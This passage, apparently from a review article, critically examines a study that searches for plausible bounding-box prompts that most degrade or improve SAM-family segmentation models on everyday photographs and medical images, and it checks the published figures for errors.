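Hiding the target before the drawing stage stopped people from tracing its edges, and anyone who forgot it could start again. Drawing from memory probably made some boxes less accurate, but people had just seen exactly which pixels counted as the object, which ordinary users have to decide for themselves. It's hard to tell whether the boxes were tighter or looser than they would be in everyday use.

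Participants drew each box by dragging between opposite corners, the most common method in labelling software. In other programs, people click two corners or the object's four outermost points, and they may make different errors with those methods. The instructions were to draw a rectangle "covering the area" of the target and didn't require a tight fit, so people had some reason to draw loose boxes.

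Boxes drawn on phones overlapped less with the tight box than boxes drawn on computers, and the difference was statistically significant. The team attributes this to small screens and the width of a finger. But boxes drawn on computers were more often off-centre or the wrong shape, and more of them covered the entire image. A box round the whole image is probably careless work. The BREPS paper mentions no filter like the one in *RClicks* for removing such work.

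A sloppier box only sometimes gives a worse mask. For the smallest SAM, the rank correlation between a box's distance from the tight box and the quality of its mask had a magnitude of 0.28. It reached 0.63 on one set of heart scans, where the objects are simple and look alike, and was as low as 0.08 on a mixed medical set. These figures seem to pool boxes from different objects, some of which are hard to segment with any box, which could hide a stronger link within each object. Still, Moskalenko and colleagues conclude that measuring how accurately people draw boxes isn't enough and that the models need testing too.

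### Trying every width and height

Fifty boxes per object leave most plausible boxes untested, so the team also took a few objects from each dataset and tried boxes of every width and height, centred on the object.

They mapped the results so that each pixel shows the IoU for the centred box that has a corner there. The maps contain broad plateaus where the mask is good, with sudden drops at their borders. The plateaus also contain small holes where the IoU is much lower. The supplement shows pairs of boxes that differ by one pixel in one coordinate and produce very different masks.

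This result depends less on how plausibility is defined than any other in the study. No reasonable rule would accept one of two boxes a single pixel apart and reject the other, and nobody draws accurately enough to choose between them. The maps don't show how often people would draw a box that falls in a hole, and very few would if the hole were only a pixel or two wide. The maps also leave out every off-centre box, which the team lists as a limitation.

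Moskalenko and colleagues suspect that the models have overfitted to the computer-made boxes used in training. That would explain why boxes near the tight one can fail, but the researchers did not retrain a model to test this.

### Measuring the distance from the tight box

The search needs a number for how far a box is from the tight box. The team borrowed the complete IoU loss, or CIoU loss, which Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-IoU Loss*, designed for training object detectors, networks that predict a box round each object. For a drawn box B and the tight box B*, the loss X is

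X = 1 − IoU(B, B*) + d²/c² + α·v

Here IoU is the IoU between the two boxes. The other two terms work as follows:

- **Centre distance, d²/c².** The distance between the two centres is d, and c is the diagonal of the smallest rectangle that contains both boxes. Dividing by c² makes the term independent of image size.
- **Shape, α·v.** With w and h for width and height, v = (4/π²)·(arctan(w\*/h\*) − arctan(w/h))². It is zero when both boxes have the same ratio of width to height. The weight α = v / (1 − IoU + v) keeps the term small when the boxes overlap little.

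X is zero when the boxes match exactly and grows as they move apart. Once two boxes no longer overlap, their IoU stays at zero however far apart they are, so a search using IoU alone would have no gradient to bring them back together. The centre term provides that gradient because it still changes with distance.

For example, a tight box might have corners at (100, 100) and (300, 200). If someone draws a box from (90, 95) to (320, 210), the drawn box contains the tight one, with a margin of 5 to 20 pixels on each side.

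| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − IoU | 1 − 20,000/26,450 | 0.2439 |
| Centre distance | 31.25/66,125 | 0.0005 |
| Shape | Both boxes are twice as wide as they are high | 0 |
| X | Sum | 0.2443 |

Nearly all of X comes from the overlap. The shape term is zero even though the drawn box is 15% too wide and 15% too tall, because it compares only the width-to-height ratios. *Focal and Efficient IOU Loss for Accurate Bounding Box Regression* (2021) criticises CIoU for this in detector training. It matters less here, because the overlap term reflects the difference in size.

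### From distance to plausibility

The team calculated X for the boxes people had drawn and looked for a curve that matched how often each value occurred. A Gamma distribution fitted best. Its density starts at zero, rises to a single peak and then falls away in a long tail. The logarithm of the density is

log p(X) = (k − 1)·ln X − X/θ − k·ln θ − ln Γ(k)

with k = 1.789 and θ = 0.121. Γ is the gamma function, which only contributes a constant here. With the numbers filled in, this becomes

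log p(X) = 0.789·ln X − X/0.121 + 3.85

The distribution peaks at X = 0.095, where the log density is 1.21. The median is about 0.18, so a typical box has an IoU of a little over 0.8 with the tight box. The box in the example has a log density of 0.72. About a third of the distribution lies beyond it, so it is a fairly ordinary box.

### The search, step by step

The quantity to maximise combines damage and plausibility. With L for the Dice loss, which rises as the mask gets worse:

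worst box: maximise L + λ·log p(X)

best box: maximise −L + λ·log p(X)

The weight λ is 0.1. (The main text describes the objective as the Dice loss minus the weighted log density, while the supplement speaks of the Dice score. Minimising that difference gives the worst box only if "Dice" means the score, which leads to the formula above.)

The procedure is short:

1. Start with the tight box.
2. Run the model and calculate how a small shift of each coordinate would change the objective.
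3. Move the four coordinates one step with Adam, the gradient method that *TETRIS* also used.
4. Clip the box to the image, and make sure that its left edge is still to the left of its right edge and its top edge above its bottom edge.
5. Repeat for 50 steps.

The learning rate is 9 for an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, so each edge can move up to about nine pixels per step. The rate shrinks in proportion for smaller images. By the fiftieth step, the average gradient was changing by no more than 1%, so the team stopped there. With the smallest SAM, a search takes less than two seconds on a fast graphics processor. Unlike the exhaustive search, it can vary all four coordinates.

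Steps of nine pixels can skip over a hole one pixel wide. Moskalenko and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss the true extremes. Running both searches on the same objects would show by how much it misses them, at least for centred boxes, but they report no such comparison.

One published result also suggests that the search doesn't always keep the most extreme box it tested. On GrabCut, MobileSAM's average IoU was 94.8% with the tight box and 96.2% with the supposedly worst box. The code repository of Moskalenko and colleagues gives the same figures. If the search started at the tight box and kept the box with the lowest IoU, the final average could not be higher than the tight box's.

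### What an improbable box costs

The penalty is soft, so the search can select any box that raises the Dice loss enough. With λ at 0.1, a 0.1 increase in Dice loss offsets a drop of 1 in log density (a density about 2.7 times lower). The box in the example is 0.49 below the peak in log density, so its penalty is about 0.05 higher than at the peak. It will rank above a box at the peak if it lowers the mask's Dice score by more than 0.05 compared with that box.

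A larger gain can make up for a much stranger box. The table shows the largest X that each gain can offset, again compared with a box at the peak. The last column expresses this X as a box that has the right centre and shape but is too large.

| Added Dice loss | Largest X | Share of the fitted distribution beyond X | Area of an oversized centred box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 19% | 1.5 times the tight box |
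| 0.2 | 0.49 | 6.5% | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 2.3% | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.3% | About 12 times |

For moderate damage, the penalty works roughly as intended. A box with twice the correct area is sloppy, but about one in 15 fitted boxes is at least that far off. However, the penalty is too weak when a mask collapses completely. At a gain of 0.5, the search can accept a box at a distance that only about one person in 300 reaches or exceeds.

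The penalty doesn't even rule out boxes that miss the object. Take a box of 20 by 10 pixels just above the tight box in the example, from (190, 88) to (210, 98). Its X is 1.06, which gives a penalty of about 0.61. If the model's mask has a Dice score of 0.95 with an ordinary box and zero with this one, the gain of 0.95 is more than the penalty. Moskalenko and colleagues added the penalty to prevent this kind of trivial failure. The search may never reach such a box, because it moves in small steps and may find a harmful box closer to the start. But then only the path of the search prevents the failure, since the box that misses scores better on the objective.

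The published results don't show how often this happens, because they don't include the distribution of X for the boxes that the search found. The team writes that the boxes remain within the range of what people would probably draw, while IoU falls by about 30 points on average. A 30-point fall from an IoU of 0.87 would add about 0.2 to the Dice loss, which can offset an X of up to 0.49. But the same average could also result if many objects were hardly affected and others failed completely under improbable boxes.

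To choose λ, the team tried values from 0 to 1 on the smallest SAM, with 50 objects from each dataset, and plotted the gap between best and worst masks against the average log density. They describe 0.1 as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other value they tried improved one of the two without harming the other. Several values on such a curve normally meet this condition, so choosing 0.1 was partly a matter of judgment. The team accepts that one fixed value may not suit every object.

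They also compared BREPS with boxes whose edges moved at random by 30%, following the method of RoBox-SAM, a medical segmentation model from 2024. Those boxes had an average log density of −0.05, and the team considers them much less realistic than its own. A box with that log density has an X of about 0.38 if it is too loose, and about 14% of the fitted distribution lies beyond that point. So the random boxes weren't necessarily outlandish, and a low average can also come from boxes that are too accurate.

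### Why the tight box gets the worst score

The search starts at the tight box, where X is zero. Because ln X falls without limit as X approaches zero, the Gamma density at the tight box is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The weight α is also undefined there, because it becomes 0/0.

Software usually avoids this by adding a tiny constant. MMDetection's *iou loss*, a public implementation of CIoU, uses 0.0000001. The BREPS paper and the repository's instructions don't describe a safeguard, but the search must have one, or the first step would fail. If the same constant were added to X, the tight box would fall about 1.0 below the peak, which is more than any possible gain in Dice, so the search would have to leave the tight box whatever the model did with it.

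The problem also affects nearly perfect boxes. If someone draws the tight box from the example but places the right edge one pixel too far out, X is 0.005 and the cost is 0.16. A centred box with 1.75 times the correct area has about the same cost, so a careful user's box is rated just as implausible as a very loose one.

This happens because the Gamma curve describes values of X, not individual boxes. Very few possible boxes have an X close to zero, and a great many have an X of 0.1 or 0.2. People may therefore draw the exact tight box more often than any other single box, even though most of their boxes are some distance from it. Similarly, few of a good player's darts land within a millimetre of a dartboard's centre, because that area is tiny, but the player may still hit any given spot there more often than an equally small spot farther out.

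The error works in the opposite direction for loose boxes. Near the tight box, the number of boxes within a distance X grows roughly with the fourth power of X, because a box has four coordinates. The probability at a larger X is therefore spread over many more boxes, so each box is less likely than the curve implies. A density over boxes would correct for this by penalising loose boxes more heavily than BREPS does, without penalising accurate ones.

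The zero at the tight box probably has little effect on the worst-case search, since the most damaging boxes tend to lie farther away. It could matter more for the best case. If the tight box or one of its close neighbours gives the best mask, the penalty pushes the search away from it, and the reported best-case IoU is slightly too low.

### Too large and too small count the same

X measures how far a box is from the tight one but not in which direction. In the example, the drawn box has an X of 0.244 and contains the whole object with some room to spare. A smaller box, from (113, 107) to (287, 194), has an X of 0.243 and almost exactly the same log density. But it cuts 13 pixels off the left and right and 6 or 7 off the top and bottom, which may remove a dog's nose and tail.

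People prefer some of these boxes to others. In *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error*, Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues (2022) asked more than 70 people to compare boxes that were too large with boxes that were too small but had the same IoU. Participants clearly preferred the larger box at IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but most had no preference at 0.9. *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (2024) puts the preference for larger boxes at about 70% for IoUs between 0.6 and 0.7. For objects with a recognisable front, people also preferred a box shifted towards the front over one shifted towards the back.

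Those participants judged boxes rather than drawing them, so their preferences are only indirect evidence of how people draw. But if people draw the way they judge, a search that treats undersized and oversized boxes alike will sometimes choose a box that cuts into the object and that hardly anyone would draw. If undersized boxes cause most of a model's errors, this inflates the gap by making the worst case look worse than it is for real users, though the effect is smaller if oversized boxes cause most of them.

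Moskalenko and colleagues acknowledge that their density is uniform over all boxes with the same CIoU, and that the real distribution may not be. One could fit a better density to the boxes they published by measuring how far each box's four edges lie inside or outside the tight box, and modelling those four distances together. This density would capture the direction of each edge's error, as well as habits such as leaving more room at the bottom than at the top.

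### One curve for every device and object

To keep the method simple and general, the team fitted one curve to all the boxes, although phone users drew less accurately than computer users and the distribution of X varied between datasets. The single curve makes the penalty too lenient for people using a mouse and too strict for people using a finger. The team mentions separate curves as possible future work.

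Object size may matter as much as the device. If a user leaves a margin of five pixels on every side, the box around an object of 400 by 400 pixels has an X of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.01. The same margin around an object of 20 by 20 pixels gives an X of 0.56 and a penalty of 0.24. If people's errors in pixels are about the same on small objects as on large ones, large relative errors are normal for small objects, and the pooled curve makes them look much rarer than they are. The search would then penalize errors too heavily on small objects and too lightly on large ones, where a box that is 100 pixels off can still have a moderate X.

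The sample is also limited. The team acknowledges that fifty objects per dataset can't cover every shape or every way in which one object hides part of another, and that 2,500 people can't represent every screen size or habit. The study also recruited its participants from a general crowdsourcing site, and someone who reads ultrasound scans for a living may draw quite different boxes round a tumour.

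### A test that found no difference

The team used Langevin sampling to draw random boxes from their density and compared them with the boxes people had made. They used a multivariate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.008, with a p-value of 0.39. Moskalenko and colleagues write that they "cannot tell Langevin samples apart from real-user bboxes" and that this justifies the penalty.

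A p-value of 0.39 means that if both sets of boxes came from the same distribution, a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time. It isn't the probability that the distributions are the same, a misreading that *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* warns against with almost the same number. A high p-value also doesn't show that the distributions are the same, because a test can miss a real difference if the sample is too small or if it measures the wrong feature. *Addressing Common Misuses and Pitfalls of P values in Biomedical Research* recommends an equivalence test for claims that two groups are the same. The researcher first sets the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then tests whether the real difference is smaller.

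The gap is better evidence than the p-value. If it comes from large samples, the two distributions are close in whatever the test compared. The paper gives neither the sample sizes nor the variables, but the reported numbers suggest that the test compared one number per box. For two samples of 25,000 with one number per box, the bound that Wei and Dudley (2011) examine in *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case* gives a p-value of about 0.40 for a gap of 0.008, very close to the reported 0.39. The multivariate bound is much looser. In the form used in *On Exact Sampling in the Two-Variable Fragment of First-Order Logic* (2023), a test on four coordinates would need more than 100,000 boxes to reach 0.39 with the same gap, but people drew only 25,000.

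So the test may have compared a single number for each box, perhaps X itself. If so, it shows that the Gamma curve fits the values of X, which is useful but not surprising, because the team had fitted the curve to those same boxes. It couldn't detect an error in direction, since a box that is too small and a box that is too large can have the same X. Comparing all four edges with those of boxes drawn by new participants would be a much harder test.

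Even a perfect result would apply only to boxes sampled at random from the density. The attack instead searches for boxes where the model fails, so it can end up in the far tail or in one unusual direction every time, even if the density as a whole matches human behaviour. A more direct check would count how many of the 50 people drew a box similar to each one the attack found for the same object. The published boxes make this possible, but 50 per object is a small sample. If one person in a hundred draws a certain kind of box, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 did.

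## How far plausible boxes move the results on everyday photographs

Moskalenko and colleagues searched for the worst and best plausible boxes for 15 models. Their seven datasets of everyday photographs contain 5,826 objects in all. The table shows results for five models on two of those datasets. The last column averages the published scores over all seven, giving each dataset equal weight.

| IoU (%): tight / worst / best box | COCO-MVal | ADE20K | Average of seven datasets |
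|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, H | 87.5 / 74.7 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 49.2 / 82.3 | 88.4 / 70.9 / 90.6 |
| SAM-HQ, L | 87.8 / 74.7 / 89.9 | 79.7 / 33.1 / 85.3 | 89.1 / 72.3 / 91.8 |
| SAM 2.1, L | 87.8 / 59.8 / 90.1 | 75.9 / 23.4 / 81.7 | 88.4 / 52.6 / 91.1 |
| SAM-HQ 2, L | 89.5 / 66.6 / 91.7 | 79.6 / 23.1 / 85.8 | 90.5 / 61.8 / 93.0 |
| RobustSAM, L | 52.1 / 4.2 / 57.9 | 53.9 / 1.9 / 61.3 | 60.5 / 4.9 / 66.1 |

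Excluding RobustSAM, the models' average scores with the tight box are within about two points of one another, but their worst-case scores are almost 20 points apart. With the tight box, SAM and SAM 2.1 tie, but in the worst case every version of SAM beats every version of SAM 2.1 on all seven datasets.

ADE20K was the hardest dataset for every model except RobustSAM, with both the tight box and the worst box. But a high score with the tight box doesn't guarantee a high score with the worst one. On the TETRIS photographs, SAM H scored 92.5% with the tight box but only 60.8% with the worst.

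The gap between SAM-HQ's best and worst results was smaller than SAM's in 18 of 21 comparisons with boxes, with all three exceptions on ADE20K, but larger in all 15 comparisons with clicks. A model that tolerates imprecise boxes may therefore still be sensitive to where the user clicks. *Segment Anything in High Quality* (2023), the paper that introduced SAM-HQ, had already compared it with SAM using randomly altered boxes, because people can't be expected to draw exact ones.

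### What fifty users got

With the boxes people drew on COCO-MVal, SAM H had a mean IoU of 85.1% and SAM 2.1 L had 85.5%. The standard deviation between users was 12.6 points for SAM and 13.1 for SAM 2.1. Users would therefore find the two models about equally good and equally unpredictable, even though their worst-case scores are 15 points apart.

On some datasets, the 50 objects that users saw were harder to segment than the rest. On ADE20K, SAM H scored 78.0% with the tight box over all 1,000 objects, but 68.1% on those 50. With users' boxes it scored 63.7% on the same 50, a loss of 4.4 points. The 14-point gap between 78.0% and 63.7% is mostly due to the harder objects.

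Averaged over the seven photo datasets, the 12 models other than RobustSAM scored between 2.7 points (SAM-HQ H) and 5.4 points (SAM 2.1 base-plus) lower with users' boxes than with the tight box on the same objects. With the worst box found by the search, they scored between 14 and 43 points lower. The tight-box score therefore only slightly overestimates the results an average user would get, but it is a poor guide to how low the score can fall for an unlucky user.

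Boxes drawn on phones were less accurate, but this hardly affected the masks. Mean IoU was at most 1.8 points lower on phones for these 12 models, and for SAM-HQ H there was no difference.

### Weaker model or easier search?

SAM 2.1's worst-case scores may be low because some plausible boxes make it produce much worse masks than SAM produces with any plausible box. Another possible reason is that the gradient search works better on SAM 2.1, in which case SAM may have equally bad boxes that the search didn't find.

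Tests with random errors can help separate these explanations because they don't use gradients. In *Looking Locally*, Traub and Butz (2025) shifted each box in a random direction and changed its width and height. At 10% noise, the shift is 10% of the box's diagonal and the sides change by 10%. For a square object, the altered box then has an IoU of roughly 0.7 with the tight box, which is a worse fit than most users' boxes. The table gives averages over six datasets, some computer-generated. FLIP is Traub and Butz's own model, and FastSAM is a small, fast alternative to SAM.

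| Mean IoU (%) | Tight box | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, H | 75.4 | 73.9 | 67.9 | 47.4 |
| SAM 2, L | 75.8 | 73.6 | 65.8 | 44.7 |
| FLIP, L | 79.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 26.3 |
| FastSAM, x | 48.9 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 43.6 |

At 10% noise, SAM 2 lost 9.9 points and SAM lost 7.5. Xiaoqi Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Inspiring the Next Generation of Segment Anything Models*, found a larger difference between the two models on DUTS, a set of photographs with one prominent object. They moved each edge of the box by up to 10% of the box's shorter side. The F-measure, which scores how well the mask matches the correct one, fell by 2.8% for SAM and 7.8% for SAM 2. But on photographs of industrial defects, the same shifts lowered several of SAM's scores and raised SAM 2's.

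So SAM 2 seems somewhat more sensitive to inaccurate boxes, at least on ordinary photographs. (Both studies tested SAM 2 rather than 2.1.) But a difference of a few points under random noise doesn't explain an 18-point difference in the average worst case. Random noise can also miss rare weak spots, so these tests don't rule out the first explanation.

GrabCut also provides good evidence that the search works unevenly. The search was meant to find MobileSAM's worst boxes, but those it found on GrabCut had a mean IoU of 96.2%, higher than the tight box. GrabCut has only 50 objects, so users drew boxes for all of them, and their boxes averaged 88.9%, about seven points lower than the search's. Users' boxes also scored lower with SAM-HQ H, averaging 92.3% compared with 94.4% for the search.

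The spread between users allows a further check. IoU can't exceed 100%, so if an object's masks average 89% and still vary a lot, some of them must be very poor. For any set of scores with mean m and standard deviation s, none of them above 1, the lowest score is at most

m − s²/(1 − m)

This limit also holds when m, s and the lowest score are averaged over many objects. For SAM H on GrabCut, m is 0.891 and s is 0.135, so the worst of the fifty users' masks for each object must average about 73% or less. The search's worst boxes averaged 83.2% on the same objects, at least ten points higher. For SAM 2.1 L, the limit is also about 73%, but the search's worst boxes averaged 61.7%.

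The search therefore missed user-drawn boxes that harmed SAM much more than the ones it found. There is no evidence of this on SAM 2.1, although the search may have missed worse boxes there too. Some of the users' worst boxes were probably careless, such as boxes around the entire image, and the search's penalty discourages those. But both models received the same careless boxes, so they don't explain why the search went below the limit for only one model.

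This calculation depends on the published standard deviations, which are inconsistent. For SAM H on GrabCut, the supplement gives about 20 points for phone users and 20 for computer users, while the main paper gives 13.5 for everyone together. The three figures can't all be correct under the same definition, because combining two groups of equal size can't reduce the spread that much. If the larger figures are right, the worst user's mask was even poorer and the search missed more.

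Both explanations probably contribute, but the published averages can't show how much. Giving SAM the worst boxes found for SAM 2.1, and vice versa, would test this directly. Another test, which needs no search, would be to run both models on the users' boxes and compare the worst of the fifty masks for each object.

### Why a closer box doesn't always give a better mask

Moskalenko and colleagues found that the rank correlation between a box's distance from the tight box and the quality of its mask was mostly 0.4 or below. For the smallest SAM, it was 0.22 on GrabCut, 0.28 on DAVIS, 0.36 on Berkeley and 0.38 on ADE20K. The Pearson correlations on these datasets were slightly higher, from 0.37 to 0.46, so a linear relationship with distance accounts for only about 14% to 21% of the variation in mask quality.

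One reason may be the plateaus and holes on the maps from the exhaustive search. A fairly sloppy box on a plateau gives about the same mask as a careful one, and a box close to the tight one can land in a hole. The distance measure also doesn't account for direction, and a box that cuts into the object gives the model less information about it than an equally distant box that leaves some room.

Pooling boxes from different objects may weaken the correlation just as much. Suppose a mug scores 95% with a careful box and 85% with a sloppy one, while a bicycle scores 60% and 50%. The careful box is 10 points better for both objects. But in the pooled scores, the sloppy box around the mug scores 25 points higher than the careful box around the bicycle, so the benefit of drawing carefully is hard to see.

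Box accuracy still matters on average. Traub and Butz report that SAM H loses only 1.4 points on average at 5% noise but 28 points at 20%. This is consistent with small errors usually being harmless and larger ones increasingly often causing sharp drops in mask quality. For a single box, though, distance from the tight box is a poor predictor of mask quality.

How much the box's accuracy matters also depends on the model's design. FLIP has the best score in the table with the tight box and the worst at 10% noise. It uses the box to choose which parts of the image to process in detail, so a misplaced box leads it to process the wrong parts. SAM instead encodes the whole image before it receives the box. Noise hardly changes FastSAM's results, but its masks are poor even with the tight box.

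### The tight box isn't the best box

The tight box is the most accurate box possible, but the search nearly always found one that gave a higher IoU. Moskalenko and colleagues report an average gain of around 3 IoU points across all ten datasets, but their published scores give about 4 points for the ten datasets and 3 for the seven photo datasets. Without RobustSAM, the gain on photographs is 2.6 points.

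The gain varies with the dataset. SAM H gained 1.6 points on COCO-MVal and 4.3 on ADE20K, and SAM-HQ L gained 5.5 on ADE20K. Scores close to the maximum leave little room for improvement, which probably explains part of the difference.

For most models, the best plausible box raises the score over the tight box far less than the worst one lowers it. Over the seven photo datasets, SAM 2.1 L gains 2.7 points with the best box and loses 35.8 with the worst. Choosing the best box would therefore improve the average mask only a little, and avoiding bad boxes would help much more.

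It also isn't clear that users could gain these 3 points, because the search uses the correct mask to find a better box and does so separately for each object. If moving the edges changes the IoU slightly and unpredictably, the best of many boxes will score higher than the tight box even if there is no general rule for drawing better boxes. The study doesn't report whether the best boxes tend to be larger than the tight box or shifted in a consistent direction.

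A rule for how much margin to leave could exist for some models, because the best margin may depend on how a model was trained. *PicoSAM3* (2026) describes a very small model that crops the picture to the box plus a margin. Its developers trained it with a 10% margin, and it performed best with that margin on both COCO and LVIS. A user of such a model should leave the margin it was trained with, but this may not suit SAM.

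### Where the 30 points come from

The study's best-known result is that plausible boxes lower IoU by about 30 points. The paper describes this both as an average performance gap and as a fall relative to the tight box. These differ because the gap also includes the gain from the best box. The table gives both, calculated from the models' published scores and averaged across models.

| Average in IoU points | Fall from tight to worst box | Gap between best and worst box |
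|---|---|---|
| Ten datasets, all 15 models | 27 | 31 |
| Ten datasets, without RobustSAM | 25 | 29 |
| Seven photo datasets, all 15 models | 29 | 32 |
| Seven photo datasets, without RobustSAM | 26 | 29 |

The gap is roughly 30 points. The fall from the tight box is smaller, at 27 points for the ten datasets, or 25 without RobustSAM.

The averages for the photo datasets are also more reliable than the ten-dataset averages, which include figures that look like copying errors. In the supplement, SAM-HQ 2's results on heart scans match its COCO-MVal results to the second decimal place, and its results on breast ultrasound match those on PASCAL, another photo dataset.

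Few models are close to the overall average fall of about 30 points. On photographs, MobileSAM and the versions of SAM and SAM-HQ lose 14 to 27 points, SAM-HQ 2 loses 29, and the four versions of SAM 2.1 lose 36 to 43. For someone choosing software, the figure for a particular model is therefore more useful than the average.

RobustSAM scores low throughout. Its three versions average 78%, 60% and 44% on photographs with the tight box, and the largest version scores lowest. Even with the best boxes found for it, that version averages only 49%. The middle version has the largest fall of any model, 56 points, and its worst-case score averages 4.9%.

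These scores may not represent the largest RobustSAM fairly. The user study and the search both include a score for the tight box on the 50 GrabCut objects, and the two scores should match. They differ by at most 1.6 points for the other 12 models, but the largest RobustSAM scores 68.5% in the user study and 54.9% in the search. On COCO-MVal, it scores 64.7% on the 50 objects that users saw and 34.2% on the full set, whereas SAM H scores 88.6% and 87.5%. The team probably ran RobustSAM differently in the two experiments.

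Another group's results also point to a problem with the setup. *Segment Any-Quality Images with Generative Latent Space Enhancement* (2025) compared RobustSAM with SAM on BDD-100K, a collection of photographs taken from cars, and found similar IoUs of 87.1% and 86.5%. The images and possibly the prompts were different, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those above. But a model that matches SAM on difficult road scenes is unlikely to score 34% on ordinary photographs with a perfect box. Until someone repeats the test, the averages without RobustSAM are safer to use.

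### Tests since January 2026

No other group seems to have published a replication of these results, and no one has published a search for the worst plausible boxes on SAM 3. *PicoSAM3* (March 2026) tests its model with randomly shifted and resized boxes and reports a gradual decline, but doesn't search for the most harmful boxes. The September 2026 attack on SAM 3 by Zhou and colleagues altered the image, so it doesn't establish the model's worst case for boxes.

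The code, the users' boxes and the results for each model are public, so a replication would not need new participants, but it would take some programming. The standard software for several of these models turns off the gradient calculations the search needs. Moskalenko and colleagues supply modified versions for the models they tested, but testing SAM 3 in the same way may require a similar change or a black-box search instead.

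## How far plausible prompts move the results on medical images

The search for harmful boxes also covered three medical collections: ACDC (MRI scans of the heart), BUID (breast ultrasound) and MedScribble (56 images from several medical datasets). Moskalenko and colleagues ran their 15 general models on each collection, along with three models that other groups had built for medicine. MedSAM is a version of SAM retrained on about 1.6 million medical images. SAM-Med2D leaves SAM's image encoder unchanged and adds small trainable modules to it. ScribblePrompt accepts scribbles as well as clicks and boxes.

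### The best and worst boxes on breast ultrasound

The search used 503 ultrasound images, each showing a benign or malignant lesion.

| IoU on BUID (%) | Tight box | Worst box | Best box | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, H | 75.3 | 58.9 | 79.1 | 20.2 |
| SAM 2.1, L | 80.2 | 49.0 | 83.2 | 34.2 |
| MedSAM | 66.9 | 56.6 | 68.1 | 11.5 |
| SAM-Med2D | 71.9 | 12.5 | 79.4 | 66.9 |
| ScribblePrompt | 49.1 | 19.0 | 62.8 | 43.8 |

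With the tight box, SAM-Med2D scores five points higher than MedSAM. With the worst box, SAM-Med2D loses 59 points, while MedSAM loses only 10. MedSAM has the smallest gap of all 18 models, but it isn't the best choice, because SAM H scores higher with the tight, best and worst boxes. MedSAM also gains little from a well-placed box.

The general models follow the same pattern as on photographs. MobileSAM and the versions of SAM and SAM-HQ score 16 to 22 points lower with the worst box than with the tight one, and the versions of SAM 2.1 and SAM-HQ 2 score 31 to 34 points lower.

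SAM-Med2D's average of 12.5% means that the search made many of its masks fail almost completely. The search may have caused some of these failures with boxes that nobody would draw, because the drop of about 0.61 in Dice outweighs the search's penalty even for a box that misses the lesion. But SAM-Med2D also did poorly with boxes that people drew, averaging 41.6% on 50 ultrasound images.

### Errors in the published figures

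The figures for the general models above come from the main paper, because the supplement's table of medical results has several mistakes. Besides the repeated SAM-HQ 2 entries, the heart results listed for the smallest RobustSAM are its COCO-MVal results, and the ultrasound results listed for SAM 2.1 L belong to SAM-HQ 2.

Some gaps in the table also don't equal the best score minus the worst. The table lists a gap of 19.88 points for MedSAM on MedScribble, but MedSAM's best and worst scores there are 47.38% and 42.41%, so the gap is 4.97. This correction lowers MedSAM's average gap over the three collections from 15.0 to 10.0 points, which strengthens the team's conclusion that MedSAM is the most robust of the three medical models. MobileSAM's gap on ultrasound is 23.7 points, as in the main paper, not 17.8.

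The heart scans have a more serious problem, because SAM B's score with the tight box is 28.47% in the search results but 89.75% in the user study. The search covered all 100 objects in the collection and the user study covered 50, but the choice of objects can't explain the difference. If SAM B averaged 89.75% on 50 of the 100 objects, its average over all 100 would be at least 44.9%, even if it scored zero on the rest. SAM-HQ B's scores differ even more, at 5.0% and 90.9%. The team may have prepared the images differently or used different parts of the heart as targets. Until someone finds the cause, the search results for heart scans are not a sound basis for comparing models.

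### What crowd workers' boxes did

The crowd workers also drew boxes on 50 images from each medical collection. They had just seen the target, so they didn't have to know what a lesion looks like.

| Mean IoU with users' boxes (%) | Heart MRI | Breast ultrasound | MedScribble |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, H | 83.1 | 63.1 | 53.7 |
| SAM 2.1, L | 79.1 | 68.1 | 54.2 |
| MedSAM | 40.3 | 63.4 | 49.2 |
| SAM-Med2D | 73.9 | 41.6 | 39.6 |
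| ScribblePrompt | 30.1 | 33.5 | 19.6 |

SAM H did about as well as MedSAM on ultrasound and better than all three medical models on the other two collections.

Imprecise boxes lowered scores more on medical images than on photographs. With users' boxes, the general models other than RobustSAM scored an average of 8.7 points lower than with the tight box on heart scans, 6.3 on ultrasound and 6.1 on MedScribble. On photographs, they lost 2.7 to 5.4 points. But scores varied slightly less between users on medical images than on photographs. For SAM H, the standard deviation was 9 to 10 points on each medical collection.

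MedScribble provides another check on the search, because the user study included 50 of its 56 images. SAM-HQ H averaged 53.4% with users' boxes and 53.0% with the worst boxes the search found. Users' boxes did about as badly on average as these worst boxes, so the search must have missed many harmful ones. For SAM 2.1 L, the worst boxes averaged 38.3%, far below the users' 54.2%. As on GrabCut, the search seems to work much better on SAM 2.1 than on the older models.

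### Twenty medical students and 600 slices

Magg, ter Wee and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting with the human-touch*, tested medical models with prompts from trained people. They recruited 20 medical students in Amsterdam to mark bones and metal implants on CT scans of the wrist, lower leg, shoulder and hip. For the main study, the team chose 370 slices, which are the cross-sections that make up a CT scan.

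The students had to try to reproduce the ideal prompts by hand, drawing the tightest box around each bone or implant (the tight box) and placing a point as far as possible from its edge (the baseline click). They first practised on up to 34 other slices and received written feedback until they followed the instructions consistently. After that, the team accepted every prompt without correction.

To measure each student's consistency, the team showed 230 of the slices a second time without telling the students. Each student therefore worked through 600 slices twice, once for boxes and once for points, which took a median of almost nine hours. On average, a box took 11.4 seconds and a point took 4.2.

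The median IoU between a student's box and the tight box was 90.6%. Only about a quarter of crowd workers' boxes were that close, according to the curve that Moskalenko and colleagues fitted to them. The most accurate student had a median of 93.3% and the least accurate 79.1%, slightly worse than a typical crowd worker.

The students' points were a median of 1.5 millimetres from the reference points. Students placed points most consistently on round bones, such as those of the wrist. The centre was harder to locate on the hip bone, which can look like an hourglass in cross-section. Boxes were least accurate around implants. For hip implants, individual students' median IoU ranged from 54% to 83%.

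### What the students' prompts cost

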